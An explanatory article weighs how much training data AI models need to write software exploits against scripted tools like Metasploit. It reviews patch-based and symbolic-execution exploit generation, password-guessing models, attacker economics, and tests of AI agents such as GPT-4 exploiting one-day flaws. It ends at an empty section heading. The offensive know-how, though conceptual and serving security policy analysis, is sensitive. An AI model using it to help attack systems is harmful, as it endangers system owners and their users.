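# How much training data AI needs to exploit software vulnerabilities, compared with scripted tools, and what it adds for attackers

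## Exploits, attack tools and learned models

Exploiting software means using a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner does not allow, such as disclose files or run an attacker's commands. People have automated parts of this work for decades. The Morris Worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours (Buchanan, Bansemer et al., *Automating Cyber Attacks*, 2020). Its author wrote every step in advance, and most attack tools since have worked the same way.

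A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from examples, which somebody has to supply. Buchanan and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that most attackers had no obvious reason to use machine learning, given this need for data and the strength of existing tools. The terms needed to judge this argument are easiest to learn by following a single software flaw.

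### One flaw, from discovery to public exploit

Suppose a company sells a program with which offices share documents over the web. One routine in it accepts data from outsiders and fails to check it properly. That mistake is a vulnerability: a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. (NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weak procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities, but an exploit tool works on flaws in software.)

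Nobody notices the flaw for years. In January, an attacker finds it and writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce a specific effect. This exploit runs commands on the servers of the company's customers. The flaw is called a zero-day because the company doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. The customers have no patch to install.

In May a researcher happens to find the same flaw and reports it. An organisation authorised to assign CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers gives it a number, and it enters the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, the entry holds the number, a brief description and any pertinent references, such as advisories. This lets everyone refer to the same flaw, but it is far from a working exploit. The company releases a patch. The flaw is now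 a one-day, meaning that it is publicly known but some owners have not yet patched it.

In June somebody posts a working exploit, and it is soon added to Metasploit, a free tool that stores ready-made exploits. A person who could not have found the flaw can now use it against any server whose owner has put off the update.

Real flaws go through these stages less neatly. CVE-2025-53770 was a flaw in SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing product. At least two groups exploited it as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after the patches shipped in late July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

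A vulnerability can stay hidden from the public for years. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40 percent of them still unknown to the public, and put their average life expectancy at 6.9 years. Once someone had found a flaw, developing a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), which reports these figures, describes the sample as the sort of flaw a government might want to keep for itself, so ordinary flaws may well stay hidden for less time.

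The later stages have become shorter. Google's analysts measured an average of 63 days to exploitation in 2018, Help Net Security reports. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly review of intrusions, puts the mean at an estimated minus 7 days, meaning exploitation often starts before a patch exists. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few very early cases can pull it below zero, so it does not show that attackers exploit most flaws before the maker patches them.

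### Finding, writing and running

The document-sharing example involves three separate jobs: finding the flaw, writing an exploit for it, and choosing and running an exploit that someone else wrote. People often use "automated hacking" to mean only one of them.

Running exploits was the first job that scripts took over. Buchanan and colleagues describe how Metasploit lists thousands of exploits, with a reliability grade for each, and helps its user check whether a given machine is vulnerable to any of them, but this process doesn't create new exploits.

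Finding vulnerabilities has also long been partly automated. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software many inputs and records which ones make it crash. *Why the Robot Hackers Aren’t Here (Yet)*, a 2021 essay from the security company Rapid7, says that many people find zero-days while they are still learning how to fuzz. After a crash, someone must still work out why it happened, whether an attacker can control it, and how to make the effect reliable. This is part of writing an exploit, which Buchanan and colleagues judged in 2020 to be still largely human work.

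Test results are easy to misread for the same reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one AI system identified 77% of the vulnerabilities that organisers had planted in real software in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. That is an impressive detection rate, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws the system could have exploited. CyberGym, a test included in the same report, checks whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability. This goes further than finding a flaw, but triggering one can fall well short of running commands on the machine.

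The three jobs also need different amounts of data, so there is no single answer to how much "hacking" takes. To run stored exploits well, a program needs a table matching each exploit to the product versions it works on, which a person can type in. To write a new exploit, a program has to analyze unfamiliar code.

### Rules that people write and rules that a model infers

Buchanan and colleagues use password guessing to show how scripted programs differ from ones that learn. Engineers can write rules, such as joining common dictionary words or replacing "S" with "$", or they can give a learning program a set of common passwords and let it work out which combinations of characters appear most often. Which works better depends on the situation. If a company steers its customers away from popular passwords, the written rules are out of date until someone edits them, while the model can update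 itself from newer passwords. If the attacker wants only a few accounts and can make only a few guesses, the rules do better because the model has too little to learn from.

Rapid7's essay illustrates this inference with a program that sees the inputs 1, 3, 7, 11 and 2 paired with the outputs 3, 7, 15, 23 and 5. The first pair fits "multiply by three", but the second rules that out. All five pairs fit "double it and add one". A model for passwords or code makes the same kind of inference with millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, and needs far more pairs to determine them. The essay expresses doubt that any model could determine the function that leads from a few dozen lines of code, scattered over several files, to a particular kind of vulnerability.

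In *PassGAN*, Hitaj (2017) trained a password-guessing model on leaked passwords and added its guesses to those of Hashcat, a standard rule-based tool. Together they matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone, so the model had learned patterns in people's passwords that Hashcat's rules did not cover.

A newer comparison, *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026), shows where one method overtakes another. It used passwords of up to ten characters from a 2009 leak, with about 9.5 million for training and about 2.4 million that were not in the training set for testing. The table gives the share of the test passwords that each method guessed.

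| Number of guesses | Hashcat (hand-written rules) | PassGPT (model trained on passwords alone) | PassGPT+ (model trained on web text, then passwords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

At 100,000 guesses, the rules recover about 2,190 passwords and PassGPT+ about 2,020. At a million, PassGPT+ leads by roughly 18,600 to 16,400, and the gap then widens. More surprisingly, the model in the middle column, which was trained only on leaked passwords, is still behind the hand-written rules at ten million guesses.

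In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) tested six learned models on eight password leaks. Rule-based tools were competitive on the smaller datasets, but the best learned models did better on average. Some model designs barely improved as the training set grew, and some got worse. The researchers also note that writing good rules takes a lot of contextual knowledge and manual labour, so scripted tools need less data but more of experts' time.

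Passwords are also among the easiest targets for a learned model to attack. They are short and all of one kind, and criminals have leaked millions of them, while Metasploit contains only thousands of exploits.

### How current models learn

PassGPT+ did well partly because it began as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that had already trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text. In this first stage, called pretraining, a model learns patterns from a very large amount of general text and code. Today pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

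Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of one kind of task. Fine-tuning PassGPT+ took the 9.5 million passwords and 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. The difference in cost matters for attackers because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and fine-tune it without paying for the pretraining. It is hard to say how much the pretraining helped PassGPT+, because Anand and colleagues also used a larger network than PassGPT's and went through the passwords three times instead of once. Some of the gain over PassGPT may come from those changes.

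In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error and receives a reward when an attempt succeeds. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where the reward is the game's score and nobody tells the program how to play. The method needs few or no human examples because practice produces the data, but it does need a place to practise and a measurable definition of success. Exploitation looks well suited to this, because a command either runs on the target or it doesn't. A whole intrusion is a worse fit, since the attacker may also care about speed and staying hidden, and those goals conflict.

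A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next. The software around the model is the scaffold, which *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines as every part of the agent that is fixed code and not model output. It includes the standing instructions and the routines that carry out the model's requests. People write most scaffolds by hand, so an agent is usually part script. The scaffold can also make a large difference to how well the agent performs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions outside testers who reportedly used scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown.

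Researchers often measure that ability with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), practice hacking tasks in which finding a hidden string proves success. A computer can check the answers, which makes CTFs convenient for training as well as testing. Their difficulty varies widely. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Both results are old for this field, but they show why a CTF score is hard to interpret without knowing which contest it comes from.

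### From script kiddies to state teams

Attackers differ mainly in which of the three jobs they can do themselves. The least skilled, known as script kiddies, can run other people's tools but cannot write an exploit. Opportunistic criminals often use the same public tools, and they want money, so they care about how many victims they can reach. More skilled criminals can adapt an exploit or write one for a one-day. State-backed teams can do all three jobs, and can hold a zero-day in reserve until they want to use it. These groups overlap, and attackers buy tools and exploits they cannot make themselves.

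*Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, distinguishes between AI making sophisticated attackers better at what they already do and AI enabling attacks by people who could not carry them out before. Improving sophisticated attackers would mostly be a worry for espionage and the security of sensitive systems. Enabling new attackers would lead to a larger number of fairly crude attacks, and DFRLab doubts that organisations would cope well, given how many already fall to known tricks.

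An attacker's skill is an imperfect guide to the danger they pose, though. In 1986 an intruder working from Hanover got into American military and research computers by trying known account names with obvious passwords such as "guest". Buchanan and colleagues note that this worked around 5 percent of the time, and the stolen documents went to the KGB. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) draw on a year of investigating real cases for the AI company Anthropic. They question the habit of using technical sophistication to judge the risk posed by attackers who use AI.

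A model's value to any of these people depends on how much more they can do with it than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. A script kiddie who already has Metasploit gains little from a model that only runs old exploits, but might gain a lot from one that writes new ones. How much training data does a model need to match or surpass the scripts, and what does an attacker gain when it does?

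## What scripted tools can do without learning

Scripted tools need no training data because a person has already worked out what to do and written it as code. How much a learned model could add depends on how much these tools can already do.

### What an exploit module contains

Metasploit is a library of small programs, or modules, that each do one job. An exploit module uses one flaw, or sometimes a short chain of them, to run code on the target. Writing one requires finding out which versions of the product have the flaw, what input triggers it, and how to get from there to a running command without crashing the program. The finished module has all of this built in, so its user just fills in a few settings, such as the target's address, and starts it.

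The code that runs on the target after an exploit succeeds comes from a separate module, the payload. Metasploit has 1,706 payloads, and the same payload can follow many exploits, so someone who writes a new exploit module can reuse an existing payload.

The *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026) from Rapid7, which maintains Metasploit, gives an example of the work this saves. Many company networks issue digital certificates that prove who a user is, and a badly configured certificate template can let an ordinary user obtain the rights of a more powerful one. Exploiting this mistake with other tools usually takes several manual steps that are easy to get wrong, but a module added to Metasploit in 2025 does them all. The user, who must already control a suitable account on the network, enters the settings and runs the module to get the certificate.

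Some tools also choose the module. Buchanan and colleagues describe an automatic mode in which Metasploit continues the attack using what the user has found out about a target. AutoSploit, a tool from 2018, leaves the user with very little to decide because it also finds the targets, by connecting Metasploit to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

### How many flaws the public collections cover

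In March 2026 Metasploit had 6,168 modules, of which only 2,629 were exploits. Apart from payloads, most of the others scan targets, gather information, or carry out tasks on a machine the attacker already controls.

Exploit-DB, a public archive, is much larger, with tens of thousands of entries, but less convenient. It stores exploits more or less as submitted, so the user may have to read and adapt the code. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits and their use, the most common kind of exploit lets a remote attacker with no account get into a network.

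People have to write these scripts, and they can't keep up with the number of new flaws. Metasploit gained 139 modules in 2025, with help from 66 contributors. One release in late August 2026 added 16 more, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026). The CVE catalogue grew by more than 48,000 entries in 2025, so Metasploit gained about one module for every 345 new flaws. That ratio overstates its coverage of new flaws, since some of the new modules aren't exploits and others cover older flaws.

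VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, counting every exploit it could find, not only those in Metasploit. Its figures give the following shares of the catalogue.

| Flaws catalogued in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | more than 48,000 | 100% |
| At least one known exploit | 10,480 | about 22% |
| Attacked by the end of 2025 | about 420 | just under 1% |

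The 22% is too high as an estimate of how many flaws have a working exploit. The number of flaws with an exploit in the same year rose by 16.5%, partly because people posted AI-generated code. VulnCheck found that much of this code doesn't work or is fake.

The last row has the opposite problem, because some of these flaws will come under attack later. VulnCheck recorded the first known attacks on 884 flaws in 2025, and fewer than half of those had a 2025 identifier. A better guide to the share that attackers ever use is to divide all the newly attacked flaws, whatever their age, by the number of new CVE entries. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts that ratio at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. (The ratio would equal the lifetime share only if both numbers held steady, and the catalogue has been growing.)

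A running count on the web page *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits* gives a similar result for the whole history of the CVE catalogue. It lists 346,880 CVE entries, 53,712 flaws with a public exploit (roughly 15%) and 4,860 that attackers have used (roughly 1.4%). The percentages are approximate because the page combines other people's lists and includes some flaws that never had a CVE number. Still, most flaws seem never to get a public exploit, and only one or two in a hundred seem ever to be attacked.

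### Working out an exploit from the program itself

Metasploit can only run what somebody has put into it. Researchers also built programs that write new exploits, well before language models could. These programs analyze the target's code and calculate an input that will exploit it, so they don't need examples of earlier exploits either.

Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but accepts names of up to 99 characters. A name of 80 characters will overflow into memory that the program uses for something else. The maker then issues a patch that rejects names longer than 64 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and work out that names of 65 to 99 characters trigger the flaw, because the old version accepts them and the new one rejects them.

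Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this comparison in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their system compared the patched and unpatched versions of a program, found the new checks, and used a constraint solver (software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) to calculate an input that only the old version would accept. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from Microsoft's patches, generally within minutes.

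A tool that generates exploits from patches could help attackers target everyone who has not yet installed the patch. The method does not work on zero-days, because they have no patch. It also requires the patch to fix the flaw by checking the input, and many patches change something else. Even when the tool finds an input that triggers the flaw, that input may only crash the program.

*AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation* (2011), by Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, described a system that did not need a patch. It used symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns in place of actual values. In the example above, the length of the name would be an unknown, n. When the program tests whether n is below 100, the analysis follows both outcomes and records the condition for each. When the analysis reaches the point where the program copies the name, the solver searches for a value of n that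 is both below 100 and above 64, and finds one. AEG then added conditions describing what the overflowing data had to contain for the attacker to take control, and solved for those too.

Each yes-or-no test in a program can double the number of paths to search, so 30 independent tests can give more than a billion. AEG limited the search to the inputs most likely to cause trouble, such as very long ones. The researchers ran it on 14 open-source projects and got 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws. But AEG needed the source code, handled only two well-understood families of memory flaw, and was not designed to defeat the memory protections that operating systems were adopting at the time.

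In 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, where seven systems attacked one another's software and defended their own without human help. Mayhem, built by a company that Brumley and two colleagues had founded, combined symbolic execution with fuzzing and won the $2 million first prize. It then finished last in the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where it competed against some of the best human teams in the world.

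The Cyber Grand Challenge was also an easier setting than real software. DARPA commissioned the programs for the contest, and they ran on a stripped-down operating system with only seven system calls, which programs use for tasks such as sending data. Linux has more than 300. This simplification made automatic analysis practical but removed much of what makes exploits for ordinary computers hard to write.

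Later work dealt with much the same kinds of flaws. *A Systematic Literature Review on Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 papers, selected from an initial 1,206 published from 2005 to mid-2023. Most of the techniques target memory flaws in C or C++ programs, or flaws in PHP and Java web applications that let an attacker inject commands through the input. Few of the research teams had released a tool that others could use.

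One likely reason for the concentration is that a successful attack on these flaws produces a clear sign, because the program either crashes or runs something that came from the input. But if a billing website lets one customer open another's invoices, nothing crashes and the code runs as written. An analysis tool can't detect this flaw unless somebody specifies who should be able to see which invoice.

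By 2020, program analysis tools could write exploits without training data, but only for some kinds of flaw. Most attackers still depended on exploits that people had written.

### The 2020 argument against machine learning

Buchanan and colleagues assessed this situation in November 2020. They argued that attackers would take up machine learning only where it gave them something they couldn't get more easily another way, because existing automation already did what most attackers wanted and attackers often lacked the data that machine learning needs.

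The Russian NotPetya attack of 2017 shows how destructive scripted tools can be without learning. It combined a common password-stealing tool with a known vulnerability, spread through thousands of networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Most IT departments realised they were under attack only after the damage was done. A state that wanted this kind of indiscriminate destruction would gain little from a more complicated program that learned.

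The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 show how far scripts can replace people. In 2015 the attackers took over the control systems and opened the circuit breakers by hand, with a separate person working on each substation. A year later they had a program, CRASHOVERRIDE, that could find the breaker controls and switch them by itself by following rules. Analysts thought its makers could easily adapt it to power grids elsewhere in the world.

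Buchanan and colleagues mostly discuss the need for data about a particular victim. A model that writes convincing emails to a company's staff needs examples of how they write to each other, and a model that hides an intruder's traffic needs examples of normal traffic on that network. The attacker can often get this data only by breaking in, and may then no longer need the model. Defenders have the data from the start. Buchanan and colleagues add that few large public datasets existed for research on cyber operations, and that a state could build its own only slowly and at considerable cost.

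Access is a much less serious problem for writing exploits. An attacker can usually get a copy of a widely used program and study it without access to a victim's systems. Buchanan and colleagues were more hopeful here, and thought machine learning might well help people find exploitable flaws, since the task involves a lot of data and depends on recognising patterns. Later sections review the evidence on whether a model needs many examples of exploits before it can write one.

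They also gave two reasons that have little to do with the amount of data. Other people can deliberately fool machine-learning systems, and people who understood both machine learning and offensive hacking were very rare. From all this they concluded that attackers are generally rational and would switch only to methods simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing tools.

Buchanan and colleagues still expected machine learning to improve targeted phishing fairly soon. They thought reinforcement learning might eventually change a great deal, and considered it unwise to rule out a usable system within a few years.

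Their judgement about most attackers might no longer hold, they wrote, if existing automation became less effective or machine learning became more accessible. If hacking tools based on machine learning became widely available, easy to use and successful, they wrote, attackers would have both the incentive and the ability to adopt them. The conclusion could therefore fail even if scripts still worked as well as they did in 2020.

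### Why attackers keep using old exploits

The best support for the first premise is an economic argument in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021). Earlier research had found that the real risk from mass attacks on the web came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in the databases, although security advice commonly assumes that attackers will use any serious flaw they can. The paper's explanation is that writing a new exploit takes a lot of effort while reusing an old one takes almost none, so an attacker should keep the old one until it stops being profitable.

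Suppose that an attacker has a working exploit for version 7 of some program. A second exploit for a different flaw in version 7 opens the same machines as the first, so it earns nothing extra. An exploit for version 8 opens new machines, but it may still be worth waiting until enough owners of version 7 have patched. The model puts the best moment to introduce the new exploit at

T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M ]

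Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit and r is the income from each compromised machine, so the attacker has to compromise C/r machines to earn back the cost. M is the number of machines that only the new exploit would let the attacker compromise, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A higher C lengthens the attacker's wait, while a higher M or r shortens it.

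From this, Allodi and colleagues predicted that mass attackers would mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and take more than 100 days to move to a new exploit. They tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million observations describes two successive attacks by which flaw each one targeted, how much time passed between them, and how many machines received both.

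Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. The later attack became more likely to target a different flaw than the same one only after around 800 days.

Two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 both came under heavy attack, which at first seemed to contradict the model, because a second exploit for the same version should have been a waste of effort. When the researchers looked at the published code, they found that one exploit was essentially a copy of the other, with the parts rearranged and the variables renamed, so it had taken almost no work to make.

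The data warrant caution. The researchers collected them in July 2013 from customers of one company, Symantec, whose software could record only the attacks it recognised. They could not tell which attacks came from the same attacker. The simpler version of their statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack reached.

The same pattern could also arise because very few people can write exploits and those few are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because underground markets have many competing sellers, but they could not rule it out. Under either explanation, an attacker with no skills has only a few exploits to choose from. Mass attackers seldom develop their own exploits and mostly take or rent what is already in circulation.

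So the first premise holds up fairly well for mass attackers in the years the data cover. They got what they wanted from a small number of old exploits and had no obvious need for machine learning. The model doesn't apply to state teams and other groups that pick a few valuable targets and can afford to develop an exploit for a single target.

In the model, attackers' willingness to keep using old exploits also depends on C, the cost of a new one. If C falls close to zero, attackers have no reason to wait and may use any flaw at any time, as standard security advice assumes. Smaller drops matter too. According to the formula, if the cost falls to a tenth, about a tenth as many new machines are enough to make it worth deploying the exploit immediately. The Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers behave this way when an exploit is nearly free. Allodi and colleagues therefore support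 what Buchanan and colleagues said about 2020, but they also give a reason to expect a change if an AI model can write exploits cheaply.

### Where the scripts run out

Scripts cover only flaws that somebody has already worked on. VulnCheck found no exploit for nearly four-fifths of the flaws catalogued in 2025. This gap matters less than it seems to, because attackers used only about 1% of the year's flaws, and the flaws they use most have many exploits. CyberScoop reports that each of the 50 flaws VulnCheck singled out for 2025 had at least 20 working public exploits, so even an unskilled attacker has plenty of scripts for them.

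But the 1% is hard to interpret. The other 99% of flaws may not be worth attacking, because they affect obscure products or give the attacker too little. Or attackers may leave many of them alone because nobody has written the exploit, as the work-averse model predicts for some worthwhile flaws. The figures can't separate these explanations, so they can't show how many more flaws attackers would target if exploits took less work to write.

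Ransomware gives clearer evidence that public scripts don't meet every criminal's needs. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. In 56.4% of cases, the first sign of the flaw was its exploitation as a zero-day. The attackers evidently had private exploits. These are scripts too, since a person could have written them in advance, but somebody had to be able to write them or pay for them. An unskilled attacker relying on Metasploit could not have carried out the same attacks at the time.

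Recent attacks also look faster than those in the 2013 data. Of the 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, VulnCheck found that 28.96% were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. But VulnCheck records the first use of a flaw by anyone, whereas Allodi and colleagues studied the bulk of attacks on ordinary computers. A few skilled groups may move quickly while everyone else keeps using old exploits. Even so, the delays measured in 2013 may no longer apply.

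Scripts can also fail on a flaw they cover if the target differs from the one they were written for. Metasploit's reliability grades, defined in Rapid7's *The Modules Page*, reflect this. A "Great" exploit can detect which kind of target it faces, or checks the version before proceeding. A "Good" one has a default setting for the most common case, such as the English edition of Windows 7 for a desktop program. A "Normal" one is otherwise reliable but depends on a specific version that it can't reliably detect. A "Low" one works less than half the time on common platforms, or hardly at all.

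These definitions show what knowledge the user of a weaker module has to supply, but not how often modules fail in practice. If a "Normal" exploit is written for one version and the target runs another, someone has to notice the difference and rewrite part of the code. A skilled attacker can do that, but a script kiddie has to find an easier target or wait for someone to publish a better module.

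## What counts as training data for exploitation

Buchanan and colleagues argued that attackers often lacked the data that machine learning needs. That claim is hard to check without defining a data requirement, which is how much of a given kind of data a model needs to reach a given success rate on a given set of targets. A figure such as "4,500 examples" means very little without the kind of data, the success rate and the targets.

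The kind of data matters because models are rarely trained from scratch. PassGPT+, for instance, was trained on web text before it was trained on passwords.

The measured success rate depends on how a test checks for success. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 real, critical flaws in web applications. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists estimated scores on this test before and after an audit led to corrections. One of the best results fell from about 57.5% to about 12.5%, with no change in training data.

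The targets matter just as much. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on exploits for more than 4,500 CVE entries. Fine-tuning improved the model's exploits for flaws that let an attacker run commands but made them worse for flaws that expose files.

Even when all three are stated, a single result only gives an upper limit on how much training data the model needs. A model that reaches the goal after 4,500 examples might have reached it after 500, and finding out requires training it on different amounts.

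### Five inputs

At least five different things go into an AI-written exploit, and people call most of them "data" at one time or another.

| Input | One unit | Who has to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining text and code | A token (a word or part of one) | People who wrote it for other reasons; the model's developer collects it |
| Pairs of description and exploit | One flaw's description, with code that exploits it | Someone who can write exploits |
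| Trajectories | The record of one attempt | A person or an agent working on a target |
| Practice environments | One vulnerable program that runs, with a check for success | An engineer, or software that converts old bug records |
| Time-of-use information | One document or fact supplied with the task | Whoever reported or fixed the flaw, or the attacker |

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes pretraining collections of a trillion tokens. The dataset of Chen and colleagues is far smaller. Its 4,500 examples average about 9,000 tokens each, so they total roughly 40 million, or 0.004% of a trillion. The exploit and its summary take up only about 1,400 tokens of an average example. People wrote the original exploits, which came from Exploit-DB and were often incomplete or cluttered. A stronger language model rewrote them and added its reasoning, which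 takes up most of each example.

A trajectory also includes the failed attempts that a finished exploit leaves out, and it can be very long. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an input that triggers a flaw and had them turn it into a working exploit. Successful runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 226 model calls.

Practice environments can take many hours to build. For CVE-Bench, setting up one vulnerable application and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 person-hours. The environment includes the application, usually with a database, and a grading program that checks for any of eight results, such as a changed table or an unauthorised administrator login. An agent can then attack the environment any number of times, and each attempt produces another trajectory.

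Some environments take much less work to build. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built 1,507 of them for *CyberGym*, largely automatically, from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each record already contained an input that crashed the program, and the researchers could trace the fix. Checking an agent's input is also simple, because it has to crash the old version and leave the fixed one running. However, this is a weaker kind of success, since a crash is not yet an exploit.

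Even a little information given to an AI agent at the time of use can help it a great deal, without any additional training. The median flaw description in CyberGym is 24 words long. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws without the description, about 9.4% with it, and more when given further material such as the patch.

### Counting human hours

There is no exchange rate between tokens and practice environments. Human labour can serve as a common measure, and it works for scripts as well. The quantity to compare is the number of hours that people spend for each working exploit:

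h = (P + E)/N + u

P is the time spent producing exploit-specific training data, E is the time spent building practice environments, and N is the number of different working exploits the trained model writes. u is the time a person spends on each exploit when it is needed, for example gathering information and checking the result. A hand-written script involves no training, so h is just the time it takes to write.

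The 40 environments of CVE-Bench represent 200 to 960 hours of work, at 5 to 24 hours each. The other numbers in this example are invented. If practice on these environments let a model write 400 exploits for other flaws, with half an hour of supervision for each, an exploit would take about 1 to 3 hours of work, including its share of the time spent on the environments. If the model wrote only 20, each would take 10.5 to 48.5 hours, and the attacker would probably have done better to write scripts. A large data requirement is therefore no obstacle if the model can reuse what it learns often enough.

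Good figures for the scripted side are scarce. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts took about 5 hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports, and much longer without a usable example. Figures for calendar time are easier to find. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit, but nobody knows how many hours of work that involved.

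For a particular attacker, P and E should include only work that this attacker still has to do or pay for. A script kiddie can use Metasploit with almost no labour because its contributors have already done the work, and the same is true of a pretrained model that anyone can download. The measure excludes computing costs and the exploit's reliability, so it needs to be read alongside both.

### GPT-4 and fifteen one-day flaws

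The best-known early experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which input led to a successful exploit. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 flaws they had been able to reproduce in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper.

The agent's simple 91-line scaffold gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search, and a way to write and run programs. The researchers did not fine-tune the model on exploits or let it practise. They gave it five tries at each vulnerability and judged the results by hand.

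With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five tries, although only 40% of the individual tries worked. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none, even with the description. Metasploit and the web application scanner ZAP also exploited none.

Of the five inputs, the researchers supplied only the information given to GPT-4 at the time of use. The other four came from OpenAI's training of the model. Without the vulnerability description, GPT-4 succeeded once instead of thirteen times, so the description clearly mattered a lot. But it can't have been enough by itself, because nine other models had it and failed every time. Fang and colleagues noticed that those models were much worse at using tools, so their failures may be weak evidence about what their training data contained on exploitation.

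Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but it exploited only one of them. Knowing which flaw to attack was apparently not enough, so the description must usually have contributed something else, perhaps technical detail or the right search terms.

### The objections

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) thinks GPT-4 succeeded in exploiting known flaws because it could search the web. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from their entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and most were only a few lines long. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web search, it failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits include. On this view, GPT-4 was good at finding and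 combining other people's exploits, which is useful automation but not the same as writing an exploit.

Rohlf's objection is serious but unproven. One failed attempt at one flaw is weak evidence, and finding a public exploit does not show that the agent found it too. Readers could settle this with the agent's logs, but Fang and colleagues did not release the logs or their code, and shared their prompt only on request.

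The experiment controls for memorisation better than it controls for search. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023. GPT-4 exploited nine of these eleven, and all four of the older ones. It could hardly have memorised exploits for flaws that had not yet been disclosed, but it could still have looked them up.

The scripted tools' score of zero is the least informative number in the experiment. Several of the flaws were in software that the scanners could not be run against, such as Python packages. Metasploit's 2,629 exploits are equivalent to less than 1% of the CVE catalogue, so its expected score on 15 flaws picked at random is about zero. Eleven of the flaws tested were also less than three months old when the paper appeared. The result confirms that scripts have gaps, but a fairer comparison would have been with a person who had the same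 descriptions and search engine, and a few hours to write scripts.

Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit costs $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert, assuming the expert works for half an hour at $50 an hour. Half an hour is plausible if the expert can copy a short public exploit. At the 5 hours that Wang and colleagues cite for reproducing a flaw, the expert would cost $250. So in the same experiment, GPT-4 can look almost three times or almost thirty times cheaper than a person, depending on whether there was an exploit to copy.

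With only 15 flaws in the sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, even if the flaws had been selected at random. They weren't, because the researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce, and those may well be easier to exploit. Shanchieh Yang, a researcher whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM, also pointed out that "one-day" is a very broad category. It can include a close relative of an old flaw or something quite new.

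### What the same group found next

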